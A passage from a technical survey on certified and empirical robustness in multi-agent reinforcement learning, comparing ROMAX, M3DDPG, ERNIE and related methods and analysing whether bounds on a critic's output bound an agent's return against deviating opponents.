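Sun and colleagues also let opponents adapt. Using three seeds, they trained both sides of predator-prey with each method, froze the prey, and trained new predators with MADDPG to exploit it. The prey's return fell for every method as the new predators learned, but ROMAX prey kept the highest return. MADDPG and M3DDPG prey did about equally well. The new predators could do anything the game allows, so most of their behaviour probably lay far outside the perturbation set that the bound covers.

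This test is harder than cross-play because the predators learn the weaknesses of one particular prey. It can't establish a worst case, because MADDPG may not find the best way to exploit that prey. Three seeds in one game is also very little evidence, and the paper shows the result only as curves.

The design comes from Li and colleagues, who used it to test M3DDPG in four games: predator-prey, physical deception, keep-away and covert communication. In keep-away, two agents try to reach a landmark and push an adversary off it. In covert communication, Alice sends Bob a message encoded with a key they share, while Eve listens in and tries to reconstruct the message.

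For direct play, Li and colleagues generated 2,500 starting positions and used the same ones for every pairing of methods. In all four games, the normal agents (the predators, in predator-prey) scored highest when M3DDPG had trained them and MADDPG had trained their adversary, and lowest when the methods were swapped. To test the agents against disruptive adversaries, they then froze the agents and trained a new adversary from scratch with DDPG, setting its reward to the negative of the agents' reward. This matters because the usual rewards don't always encourage an adversary to do harm. Eve, for example, earns points for reconstructing the message, not for disrupting Bob. M3DDPG agents ended with higher reward than MADDPG agents in all four games, though Li and colleagues don't state how many training runs the comparison is based on.

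Sun and colleagues' tables include the same four pairings of MADDPG and M3DDPG for two of these games, and the earlier result replicates in only one. In predator-prey, M3DDPG predators again earned the highest predator reward of the four pairings when they faced MADDPG prey. If the result also held in physical deception, the pair of agents would do best when trained with M3DDPG against an adversary trained with MADDPG. However, M3DDPG pairs earned 0.248 against MADDPG adversaries, about half of what MADDPG pairs earned against the same adversaries, and M3DDPG's combined score was below MADDPG's.

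Sun and colleagues suggest that M3DDPG did worse because it is sensitive to its step size, and they count it as an advantage that ROMAX has none. Having no step size to tune is convenient, though ROMAX has other settings to tune, including ε, κ and β. But M3DDPG's sensitivity also means that ROMAX may have beaten a badly tuned version of it. Li and colleagues had tried three step sizes, while Sun and colleagues don't report which one they used or how they chose it.

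### Did the proof make the difference?

The ROMAX paper reports returns but no certified values for the trained policies, no relaxation gaps, and no share of positions in which the bound stayed above some required level. Readers can't tell whether the final bounds were close to the critic's true minimum or far below it. This is a strange omission for a method whose main appeal is the certificate, and it would have been easy to fix. The critics' hidden layers have only 64 units, so a slower, more exact verifier could have checked a sample of positions after training.

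Without those figures, several explanations fit the results equally well. ROMAX may anticipate the worst opponent actions, as intended. It may also be that lowering the critic's value wherever it is sensitive to the opponents makes the agent generally cautious, whether or not the size of the reduction comes from a proven bound.

The second explanation is plausible because the perturbation set is so small. Suppose that no neuron in the critic can switch between active and inactive within the set. The critic is then linear there, and its exact minimum is

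$$Q_i(o,a_i,\mu_{-i}(o_{-i})) - \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_{a_{-i}}Q_i\rVert_q$$

where $q$ is 1 if each action number may change independently by up to ε. In other words, it is the ordinary value minus a penalty for sensitivity to the opponents' actions. IBP also subtracts a penalty, but a larger one. For the example critic at ε = 0.1, the ordinary value is 1, the exact penalty is 0.05 and IBP's is 0.25.

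If no neuron switches between active and inactive, neither penalty changes when the agent adjusts its own action slightly, so the bound pushes the actor in the same direction as the critic's ordinary value at the opponents' expected actions. The bound can push the actor in a new direction only if some neurons might switch, and nobody has reported how many of ROMAX's did. The penalty in the critic's targets does vary between positions, so training still teaches the agent to avoid positions where much depends on the opponents' actions, though a penalty with no proof behind it could teach this too.

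There is an even simpler possibility. ROMAX's bound is centred on what the opponents' current policies would do, not on their recorded actions. Even with ε set to 0, it would therefore train the actor partly on more up-to-date information than MADDPG uses. Separating these explanations would take comparisons that Sun and colleagues did not run:

| Put in place of the bound | What it would mean if this did as well as ROMAX |
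|---|---|
| The critic's value at the opponents' current actions (ε = 0) | Up-to-date actions explain the gain |
| The critic's value at random actions from the same set | Variety in training is enough |
| The lowest value found by, say, 20 gradient steps within the set | A thorough search is enough, without a proof |
| The ordinary value minus a penalty on sensitivity to opponents | Smoothing is enough |

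A fifth comparison would replace the loose mixture of IBP and CROWN-IBP with a tighter bound. If the accuracy of the bound matters, the policies should improve. If they stay the same or get worse, ROMAX works for some other reason. All of these runs would need the same ε and κ and equal tuning effort.

### What smoothness and noise achieve without a proof

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) ran comparisons of this kind in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* for a different method, ERNIE, which doesn't prove anything about the trained network. ERNIE uses a few gradient steps to search for the small change in an agent's observation that most alters its action, and penalises the policy for that alteration. A variant called ERNIE-A penalises changes in a global action-value when a few agents change their actions, which is close to the smoothness penalty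 that ROMAX needs as a control.

The main test was traffic-light control. Four agents learned to run the lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions and were then tested in conditions they had not trained in. Each method was run five times. When an attacker changed the action of one randomly chosen agent 3% or 5% of the time, ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than the two methods without it. A control that used random Gaussian noise instead of the worst change performed well with Gaussian noise in the observations, but badly when the cars drove at a different speed. In this setting, training with random noise was therefore not enough, at least for changes unlike that noise.

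A higher score under disturbance does not by itself show that a policy is more robust, since the policy may just be better at the task. ERNIE combined with COMA, another method with a centralised critic, scored −78.4 in ordinary traffic and −102.5 under strong observation noise, while COMA alone scored −94.0 and −113.2. ERNIE was better in both conditions, yet it lost 24 points to the noise and COMA alone lost 19. At a tenth of that noise level, ERNIE lost less than COMA alone, 8 points compared with 14. ROMAX's cross-play results are ambiguous for the same reason, because a prey that is better at running away will also score higher against unfamiliar opponents.

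ERNIE's benefit also depended on the underlying algorithm. When Bukharin and colleagues copied the four trained agents across a six-by-six grid, ERNIE raised the score of QCOMBO, a method based on Q-learning, from −320.7 to −152.6. It slightly lowered COMA's score, from −330.6 to −337.3.

In four small games of the same family as tag, they added noise to the agents' observations and found, to their surprise, that minimax training with M3DDPG gave some protection. M3DDPG trains agents against changed actions rather than noisy observations. Because the benefit carried over to a different kind of disturbance, it looks more like general smoothing than preparation for particular opponent moves.

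ERNIE is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams trained with ERNIE won an average of 43.2% of games under the paper's new attack, with task averages from 17.2% to 93.0%. Comparisons with random disturbances have also become more common. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes ERNIE, several baselines trained against deliberate attacks, and one whose training forces a random action on one agent with 30% probability at each step.

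### Minimax training under direct attack

Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, attacked trained predators in a version of tag with three predators and one prey. The attack takes 20 gradient steps to change the predators' observations by up to 0.02 per number, and another 20 to change their actions by up to 0.05. With all three predators under attack, the team's average reward per episode was:

| Training | No attack | Random changes to actions | Gradient attack on actions | Gradient attack on observations and actions |
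|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 134.6 | 133.1 | 129.7 | 127.3 |
| M3DDPG | 136.3 | 136.9 | 129.5 | 127.4 |

M3DDPG gave no visible protection. Its score fell by 6.9 points under the gradient attack on actions and MADDPG's by 4.9, but this difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Single episodes vary with a standard deviation of about 70, so an average over the 2,500 episodes in each cell has a standard error of about 1.4, not counting variation between training runs. In the table, random changes do much less damage than deliberate ones of the same size, so a test with random noise alone can make a policy look safe.

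It is not a strong test of minimax training, though, because Guo and colleagues used an M3DDPG step of 0.001 times the critic's gradient. Unless that gradient was very steep, the changes in training were much smaller than the 0.05 the attacker could use. They also adapted M3DDPG to a critic that all agents share. The result still suggests that a policy trained for the worst case may be no safer against disturbances larger than those used in training.

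M3DDPG also has a mixed record outside multi-agent games. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) tested it on simulated single robots. M3DDPG did about as well as the paper's own minimax version of DDPG in many scenarios, but significantly worse on a hopping robot with an adversary.

### ROMAX in other hands

The closest thing to an independent test of ROMAX is the 2023 comparison mentioned at the start of this section, from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*. The paper introduces MIR3, which discourages agents from letting their actions depend too much on what they have observed so far, so they are less likely to follow an agent that misbehaves. MIR3 never simulates an adversary during training.

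The experiments compare MIR3 with ROMAX, M3DDPG, ERNIE and others on six StarCraft tasks and on a task in which ten robots must gather in one place. Each method had five training runs. After training, an adversary took over each agent in turn and learned to minimise the team's reward while the other agents' policies stayed fixed. MIR3 performed best against these adversaries on all seven tasks. The robust baselines had done well against the adversaries they met in training but failed against the stronger ones at test time.

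ROMAX helped somewhat in the simulated gathering task. Its robots came together and chased the adversary-controlled robot, but eventually stopped and let it get away. M3DDPG and ERNIE robots gathered quickly and then stayed far from it. On ten real robots in a two-metre arena, all four robust baselines did substantially better than MADDPG, although the adversary still misled one or more robots. MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward than the best of these baselines.

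It is hard to say how much this counts against ROMAX. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who set κ to 0.1 in StarCraft and 0.01 for the robots and don't list the radius of the perturbation set. At a κ of 0.01, the critic's ordinary value makes up 99% of ROMAX's objective, so the bound can't have had much influence. Giving an adversary complete control of an agent is also a much bigger change than the small deviations ROMAX trains for. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests such hostile policies separately from random moves and from actions chosen for immediate harm, and applies each kind either heavily to one agent or occasionally to all. ROMAX has results for only a few of these cases, and none for the case it should handle best, in which every opponent deviates slightly in the most harmful way.

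Nobody appears to have repeated Sun and colleagues' two original experiments, and no later work seems to train policies on proved bounds over other agents' actions in a centralised critic. Later certification work for teams uses other methods. Mu and colleagues, for instance, add noise to each agent's observation many times and have the agent take the action it chooses most often. They then certify how much an attacker can alter the observation without changing that choice.

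## Does a bound on the critic also bound the return the agent receives?

A bound on the critic does not by itself bound the return. A certificate for the prey shows that a network's output stays above $L$ at one position in the game. Anyone who deploys the policy wants to know how much reward the agent will collect over a whole episode if the others keep misbehaving. These are different claims, and verification proves only the one about the network:

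| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The critic's output is at least $L$ for every opponent action in the perturbation set | Neural network verification |
| The true action-value is at least some number for the same actions | A limit on the critic's error there |
| The return is at least some number if the opponents deviate at every step | A limit on the damage at every state they can bring about |

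In the ROMAX paper, Sun and colleagues define $Q_i$ as the expected return and later assume that $Q_i$ is a neural network. Using one symbol for both makes the gap between the network and the true value easy to miss. They also expect "certified and improved robustness" to help policies work on real robots, but the certificate applies only to the network.

### From the network to the true value

Write $\hat Q_i$ for the network and $Q_i$ for the true action-value. Suppose the network overestimates the true value by at most $\delta$ at every opponent action in the perturbation set. Then

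$$Q_i(o,a_i,a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \hat Q_i(o,a_i,a_{-i}) - \delta \;\ge\; L-\delta \qquad\text{for all } a_{-i}\in\mathcal{B}_{-i}$$

In an earlier example, the verifier proved that the prey's critic stays above −9, which was enough for a designer who required at least −10. If δ is 2, the true value could be as low as −11, so the proof no longer guarantees that the requirement is met.

Verification can't reveal such errors. The example critic outputs 0 when the predator pushes hard to the left. If the prey's true value after that push is −5, the bound of "at least 0" still holds for the critic's output but not for the prey's value in the game.

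In practice δ is usually unknown, because the training data may contain few of the actions that matter. The buffer holds the actions that the opponents' earlier policies chose, plus random noise, while the perturbation set contains every combination of actions near their current choices. In tag, the worst combination may shift all 15 numbers in the predators' actions. If the noise moves each number up or down independently and with equal probability, all 15 move in the harmful direction in only one record out of 32,768 on average.

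*Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) gives a small example of this problem. Two agents each choose between A and B with equal probability. After four rounds, each may have chosen A twice and B twice, as expected, without the two ever choosing the same action in the same round. A critic trained on those rounds has to estimate the value of the missing combinations without data. *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) compares this to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that giving some records more weight doesn't help if an action is missing from the records.

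*Improving monotonic optimization* trains several critics and measures how much they disagree in order to penalise uncertain values. Disagreement is a useful sign that an estimate may be unreliable, but critics trained on similar records can make the same mistake and agree on a wrong value.

A proven bound on δ is hard to obtain even for simpler critics. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) bounds the error of a critic that is a weighted sum of features. Its analysis of the policy relies on a bound on the mean squared error, which can be small even if a few estimates are badly wrong. The paper also bounds the error at every point, but this bound is little more than the critic's largest possible output plus the largest possible true value.

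We can calculate part of the critic's error in tag. The game stops after 25 steps, but the observations include no clock, so the critic gives the same output for a position whether 20 steps remain or one. If a program follows ROMAX's formula for the target literally, the critic learns the value of an endless game. ROMAX predators earned an average reward of 0.132 per step against ROMAX prey. At that rate and with $\gamma=0.99$, a predator's discounted return is 13.2 in an endless game and 2.9 in a 25-step game. Leaving aside the effect of κ, the predator's critic would be about 10 points too high at the start. The prey's average reward was negative, so the same mismatch makes its critic too low, which does not invalidate a lower bound.

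Collisions cause another error. A tiny difference in a predator's push can decide whether it hits the prey or just misses. The positions afterwards are almost the same, but the prey's reward differs by 10, so its true action-value jumps by about 10. A ReLU network's output cannot jump. Close to the edge between a hit and a miss, the critic must therefore be wrong by at least about 5 points on one side or the other. (It could avoid overestimating by being too low on the side of the near misses, but nothing in its training favours this.)

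### Measured errors

Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, compared the estimates of MADDPG's critic with the rewards agents earned in a navigation task from the same family as tag. Starting from states and actions in the buffer, they played 200 continuations of 100 steps each and compared the average discounted reward with the average estimate. Across five runs, the critic tended to overestimate, especially early in training. It didn't overestimate in every run, but the runs where it did ended with significantly worse policies.

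Overestimates tend to spread because the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, even by mistake, and those mistaken ratings then enter the critic's next targets. The actor chooses underestimated actions less often, so those errors spread less. Ackermann and colleagues therefore trained two critics for each agent and used the lower of their estimates in the target. These critics underestimated the true values, and the agents received higher returns.

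For a certificate, a critic that underestimates the return is safer than one that overestimates it. A verifier could bound both critics, and the smaller of the two bounds would hold for the smaller of their outputs. But a critic found to underestimate on average in one task could still sometimes overestimate.

*QSIM* (2026) reports the same bias in QMIX, which combines the action-values of individual agents into one value for the team. On several StarCraft tasks, QMIX's estimates rose well above the returns the team received. *QSIM* attributes this to the training target, which always uses the action with the highest estimate.

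*Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) gives the size of the effect for a single agent. If errors in the action-values are independent and spread evenly between $-e$ and $e$, and there are $m$ actions, choosing the highest estimate makes the target too high by an average of up to

$$\gamma\, e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With five actions, errors of up to 1 point and $\gamma=0.99$, this overestimate is 0.66 points for a single update. Taking a minimum over the opponents' actions tends to cause an underestimate instead, because it favors actions that the critic rates too low. Minimax training combines the maximum and the minimum, and nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger in M3DDPG or ROMAX.

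*B3C* (2025), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, caps the critic's targets at the best return in the data or a multiple of it. This prevents extreme overestimates, but a value well below the cap can still be far too high for a particular state.

All these measurements are averages. The δ in a certificate must bound the largest overestimate in the perturbation set, including at untested opponent actions, so a small average error doesn't show that δ is small.

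### Opponents that deviate at every step

Even with a perfect critic, a bound on the ordinary action-value would cover only one deviation, because this value is defined with all agents following their policies afterwards. Real opponents may deviate at every step.

Suppose that at every reachable state, no allowed deviation lowers the prey's ordinary action-value by more than $\Delta$. Let $J_k$ be the prey's expected return if the predators deviate during the first $k$ steps and then follow their policies. $J_0$ is the ordinary return, and $J_{25}$ is the return if the predators deviate throughout the game.

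To compare $J_k$ with $J_{k+1}$, imagine two games that are the same for the first $k$ steps. At the next step the predators follow their policies in one game and deviate in the other, and from then on they follow their policies in both. The ordinary action-value measures exactly this difference. The extra deviation therefore costs at most $\Delta$, discounted by $\gamma^k$, and adding up all 25 differences gives

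$$J_0 - J_{25} \;\le\; \Delta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{24}) \;=\; \Delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^{25}}{1-\gamma}$$

If the game never ends, the loss is at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier on $\Delta$ is 100 for an endless game and about 22.2 for a 25-step game, so a $\Delta$ of 0.05 limits the loss to 5 points in the endless game and about 1.1 points in the 25-step game.

This argument is a form of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002. The lemma gives the loss exactly:

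$$J_{\text{ordinary}} - J_{\text{deviating}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(V_i(s^t) - Q_i(s^t,a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)\big)\Big]$$

$V_i(s)$ is the value of state $s$ when everyone follows their policies, and the expectation is over games in which the opponents deviate. *DICE* (2026), which studies coordination among language models, states the lemma for any two joint policies, including those that depend on the full history. Opponents who plan ahead are therefore covered, as long as each of their actions stays in the perturbation set.

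A verifier can help to bound Δ. Let $D$ be the largest difference, over all reachable states, between the critic's output at the opponents' expected actions and its proved lower bound. The critic may be too low by δ at the expected actions and too high by δ at the worst ones, so

$$\Delta \;\le\; D + 2\delta$$

Here δ has to limit errors in both directions, at every reachable state. For the example critic at ε = 0.1, the true drop is 0.05, from 1 to 0.95. If every state were like this one, the critic's error would quickly become the main problem:

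| δ | Limit on Δ | Largest loss over 25 steps | Largest loss in an endless game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 5.6 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 23.3 | 105 |

The relaxation gap is multiplied in the same way. ROMAX's mixture of bounds would give 0.77 for this critic, a drop of 0.23. The limit for 25 steps would then rise from 1.1 to 5.1, even with a perfect critic.

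Turning the largest loss into a minimum return also requires the ordinary return $J_0$, which is easy to estimate well by playing many games with the trained policies.

### Danger that builds up

The limit on Δ must hold at every state that deviating opponents can bring about, not only at states that occur in ordinary play. Suppose a predator's policy is to keep its distance from the prey. Each deviation brings the predator one unit closer, and it returns to its starting position as soon as it follows the policy again. If it deviates eleven times in a row, the eleventh deviation causes a collision, and the prey loses 10 points and the game ends.

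During the first ten steps, no deviation lowers the ordinary action-value, because this value is calculated on the assumption that the predator will back off at the next step. A certificate at any of those positions could correctly give a loss of 0. Yet eleven deviations in a row make the prey lose $10\times0.99^{10}\approx9.0$ points.

The lemma still holds, since Δ is 10 at the last position, but its limit for 25 steps is 222 points. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses a finer version of the argument to limit how much a player can gain by deviating. It finds the largest one-step gain for each step separately and adds these up. In the example, no collision can happen before the eleventh step, and counting the possible loss only from then on reduces the limit to 127, still far above 9.0.

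Tag is a less artificial example of the same problem. In some positions, a small change in a predator's push turns a near miss into a collision, so Δ is about 10 even for a perfect critic. The lemma then limits the loss to 222 points, or about 22 collisions, which is almost useless to a designer. The lemma is more promising for games whose rewards change gradually, such as physical deception, where the pair's reward depends on distances.

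Liang and colleagues criticise step-by-step certificates because an action that looks safe now can lead to states where the next attack does great damage. Their experiments with attacks on an agent's observations support this. In the video game *BankHeist*, an agent trained with RADIAL, which uses bounds on the action-values at each step, scored 1,178 without an attack. It scored 1,176 under a gradient attack that considers one step at a time, but only 508 under an attacker that had learned to reduce the total score.

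### When the critic already includes some worst cases

The lemma applies to the ordinary action-value, which ROMAX's critic estimates only if κ, the weight of the bound in its training target, is 0. Otherwise the critic's output already accounts for some harmful opponent actions at later steps, so the difference between that output and its lower bound is not the loss used in the lemma.

A similar argument does work for the value that such a critic is meant to learn. Let

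$$\tilde V(s) = (1-\kappa)\,\hat Q_i\big(s,\mu_i,\mu_{-i}\big) + \kappa\,L(s)$$

be the mixture that appears in the target. Suppose that the critic never exceeds its own target by more than $\eta$, at any reachable state and for any allowed opponent action. The expected reward at each step is then at least $\hat Q_i - \eta$ minus the discounted value of $\tilde V$ at the next state. Since $\hat Q_i$ is at least $L$, adding up the rewards of an endless game gives

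$$J_{\text{deviating}} \;\ge\; \tilde V(s^0) - \frac{(1-\kappa)D+\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $D=0.23$, $\kappa=0.5$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a critic that fits its targets perfectly, the return could be 11.5 points lower than $\tilde V$ at the starting state. If $\kappa=1$, the term with $D$ disappears, because the value already assumes harmful actions at every step. A looser bound then weakens the guarantee by lowering the starting value, but it no longer adds a penalty at each step.

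### A value function with the worst case built in

Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR-RL, takes this approach. Its separate worst-case critic learns from a recursion called the worst-attack Bellman operator:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that the attacker could trick the agent into taking in the next state. Replacing this set with the opponents' perturbation set would make the recursion give M3DDPG's $Q_M$ for opponents with limited deviations.

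Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this recursion converges to the value under the worst possible attack. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, as in Nie and colleagues' proof for disturbed actions. With $\gamma=0.99$, 69 rounds are enough to halve the error.

In the creeping predator example, this gives the position just before the collision a worst-case value of −10. The position before that has a value of $0.99\times(-10)=-9.9$, and discounting each step back to the start gives −9.0. This is exactly the prey's return against the worst predator, with no multiplier of 22 or 100.

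The proof applies to the exact recursion, which training only approximates. WocaR-RL trains a neural network to reduce the average squared error on batches of stored records. If the network satisfied the recursion to within $\eta$ for every state and action, its values would be within $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true worst case. An error of 0.05 could thus become an error of 5, because the factor of 100 applies again, this time to the fitting error. A low average error on stored records doesn't establish a bound $\eta$ that holds for every state and action, especially for states that only an attacker would bring about. For continuous actions, the gradient search for the minimum can add further error, although Liang and colleagues found that 50 steps converged well.

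During training, the learned worst-case values followed the same trend as the rewards of two simulated walking robots under the strongest attack found. The scales differed because the program rescales rewards to keep learning stable, so the comparison doesn't show that the learned value is a lower bound on the return. There may also be a stronger attack that reduces the rewards further.

In *BankHeist*, WocaR-RL scored 754 against the attacker that reduced RADIAL's score to 508, so training on long-run worst cases seems to help even without a proof. WocaR-RL still lost more than a third of its ordinary score of 1,220.

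### Checking positions one at a time

A certificate for tag applies to one joint observation, while the lemma needs a limit at every reachable state. A state consists of 20 numbers: the positions and velocities of four agents and the positions of two obstacles. Testing only ten values of each number would take $10^{20}$ certificates and would still leave out the states between those values.

Random checks can support a weaker statement. If 10,000 randomly chosen positions all pass, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of positions fail. But the 0.03% applies only to positions drawn in the same way as the sample. If the sample comes from ordinary games, opponents who deviate from ordinary play can steer towards the rare failures and make them common.

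The lemma's expectation has the same problem, since it is over the states that occur when the opponents deviate. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) bounds the error that results when a training method uses states from the old joint policy to predict the return of a new one. The bound assumes that the differences in action-value are known exactly. The paper concludes that each agent's policy should change only a little, particularly when there are many agents.

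Unvisited states can break a guarantee even if there is no error elsewhere. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies agents that learn by imitating experts in a Nash equilibrium, where none could do better by changing strategy alone. It describes a two-player game in which the imitators copy the experts exactly in every state the experts visit, but have no record of how to respond in one other state. A player who deviates can steer the game to that state and then to one with high rewards for itself, and its gain grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

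A verifier could instead cover whole regions by letting the observations vary along with the opponents' actions. It would then have to bound the actor and the critic together, because the prey's action depends on what it observes. Verifiers already do similar analyses for control systems with two to six state variables. For tag, dividing the range from −1 to 1 into steps of 0.1 for each of the 20 numbers would produce about $10^{26}$ boxes. Many of these would be unreachable or easy to combine, but probably not enough to make the task practical.

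### What proofs over a whole episode assume

Several results from 2026 limit how much an agent's value can change when other agents change their policies. Their assumptions show what is missing for a neural critic. In Bergerault and colleagues' paper, rewards are normalised, and the policies of $n$ agents differ from those of the experts by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}$ on average, over the states that the experts visit. No agent's value can then fall by more than

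$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The denominator contains $(1-\gamma)$ twice because a different action can change both the immediate reward and the next state, whose value may be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. With four agents and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $40{,}000\,\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}$. The value cannot change by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}$, which can be as large as 2, is below 0.005.

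*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) also shows that values change gradually with all players' policies. The proof changes the players' policies one at a time and adds up the effects, and it requires a bounded cost at every step. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a similar result for a player's value when it responds optimally to its opponent. It restricts both players to policies fairly close to a reference policy, and the limit on each step's contribution grows with the length of the game.

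All three results measure the difference between two policies by comparing their action probabilities. This suits opponents that occasionally act differently, but not predators that always push slightly harder than expected. If a predator that always pushed at 0.5 now always pushes at 0.51, its old and new policies have no action in common, so the distance between them is the maximum possible.

*Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the actions have moved, so a change from 0.5 to 0.51 counts as small. But the proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that rewards and transition probabilities change gradually. Tag violates both assumptions because its positions are continuous and its rewards jump at a collision.

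Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, follow errors in estimated action-values through a whole episode. Their agents are averse to risk and choose somewhat randomly, which makes their policies change smoothly when the estimates change. If the parameters of the value estimates are within $\bar\delta$ of the correct ones at every step, the agents' value differs from the value at the exact equilibrium by at most a constant times

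$$\frac{H\,B\,\bar\delta}{\mu}$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $B$ is the largest possible value, and $\mu$ measures how strongly risk aversion and randomness smooth the policies. With rewards between 0 and 1, $B$ is at least $H$, so for 25 steps the error is multiplied by at least 625, before dividing by $\mu$. The result also requires that the set of actions is finite, that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and that the way of handling risk doesn't amplify errors from one step to the next. In such a game the true action-values are linear too, so an error limit on a few parameters covers every state, but a neural critic has no comparable guarantee.

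The proposition gives no bound on the damage a deviating partner can do. Gonzales and colleagues measured that damage in a two-player cooking game by replacing the partner's action with a fixed one 30% of the time. Moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their ordinary reward, while agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium kept less than 40%.

For a neural network, a proof over the whole episode could avoid both the critic's error and the distances between policies by checking a recursion directly. Suppose a function $U$ satisfies

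$$U(s) \;\le\; r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U(s')\big],\qquad a_i=\mu_i(o_i),$$

at every reachable state and for every allowed opponent action. Each reward then makes up for any fall in $U$, after discounting, and in an endless game with bounded values the return from the start is at least $U(s^0)$. It doesn't matter how accurately $U$ estimates anything, as long as the inequality holds. The verifier would need the game's rewards and rules of movement as well as the network, and it would have to cover all reachable states, not just the ones in the buffer.

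## Which threats fall outside the certificate, and what other guarantees cover them?

A certificate like ROMAX's protects the prey only against small deviations from the actions the predators' policies would choose. It doesn't cover predators that follow an entirely different plan, errors in the prey's sensors, false messages from teammates, or differences between the simulator's physics and the real world's. Researchers have developed guarantees for most of these threats, but they certify different things under different assumptions, so one can't simply combine them.

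### Opponents with a different strategy

The perturbation set covers only a tiny fraction of the actions opponents can take. With ε = 0.1, each of the predators' 15 action numbers stays within a window at most 0.2 wide, out of a range from 0 to 1. The set therefore contains at most $0.2^{15}$ of all joint actions, or about three in a hundred billion.

Harmful behaviour can be far from the expected actions. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze the policies of simulated humanoids that had learned two-player games, and trained new opponents against them. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The new blocker usually won by falling over and lying on the ground, where it couldn't block anyone. The runner had never met an opponent like this and lost its balance. Runners that couldn't see the blocker's position did much better.

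Programs that play Go have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The adversary won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, without playing well itself. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three kinds of defence and finds that newly trained adversaries overcome all of them.

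In Go, it isn't clear what a small change to a move would be. The same problem arises in tag if the agents choose from a list of five actions. A program usually gives such an action to the critic as a row of zeros with a single 1, so "push right" might be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Every other action differs from this by 1 in two places. With ε = 0.1 and $p$ equal to infinity, the perturbation set therefore contains only one real action, the expected one. It also contains mixtures such as (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0), which no agent can take. If the opponents act at random, a mixture could represent a small change in their probabilities, but the critic learned from real actions, and its output for a mixture need not equal the average of its outputs for those actions.

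For discrete actions, it makes more sense to limit how many opponents may deviate from their expected actions. Three predators with five actions each have only 125 joint actions, so a program can evaluate all of them and find the critic's exact minimum without a verifier. Ten such opponents have almost ten million joint actions, but allowing at most two of them to deviate leaves only 761 to evaluate.

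With continuous actions, a designer could enlarge the set to include every legal move. Each number in the action would then range from 0 to 1, making the ranges in the critic's first layer about five times as wide as with ε = 0.1. The bound would be much looser and would still cover only one step, while the fallen blocker stays on the ground for longer than that.

Kazari and Dán's Bayesian method prepares a team for several classes of hostile teammate. These classes cover much more varied behaviour than a small ball around the expected actions, but the method relies on gradient search, so it provides no certificate.

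### Choosing actions under sensor error

ROMAX's certificate also assumes that the joint observation is correct. If a sensor places a predator to the left of its true position, the prey's policy may choose the wrong action, and the certificate will apply to the reported position rather than the true one.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used verification bounds for this problem before How co-authored ROMAX. Their method, CARRL, protects a single agent that chooses from a short list of actions. The agent knows that the true state $s$ lies within some distance of the observed state $\hat s$. For each action, CARRL proves a lower bound on the action-value over all such states, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound:

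$$a = \arg\max_{a_j} Q_l(\hat s,a_j),\qquad Q_l(\hat s,a_j)\le \min_{s\in\mathcal{B}(\hat s)}Q(s,a_j)$$

The bound comes from a linear relaxation similar to CROWN. The permitted error can differ between inputs, so a designer can allow a large error in another agent's position and none in the agent's own size.

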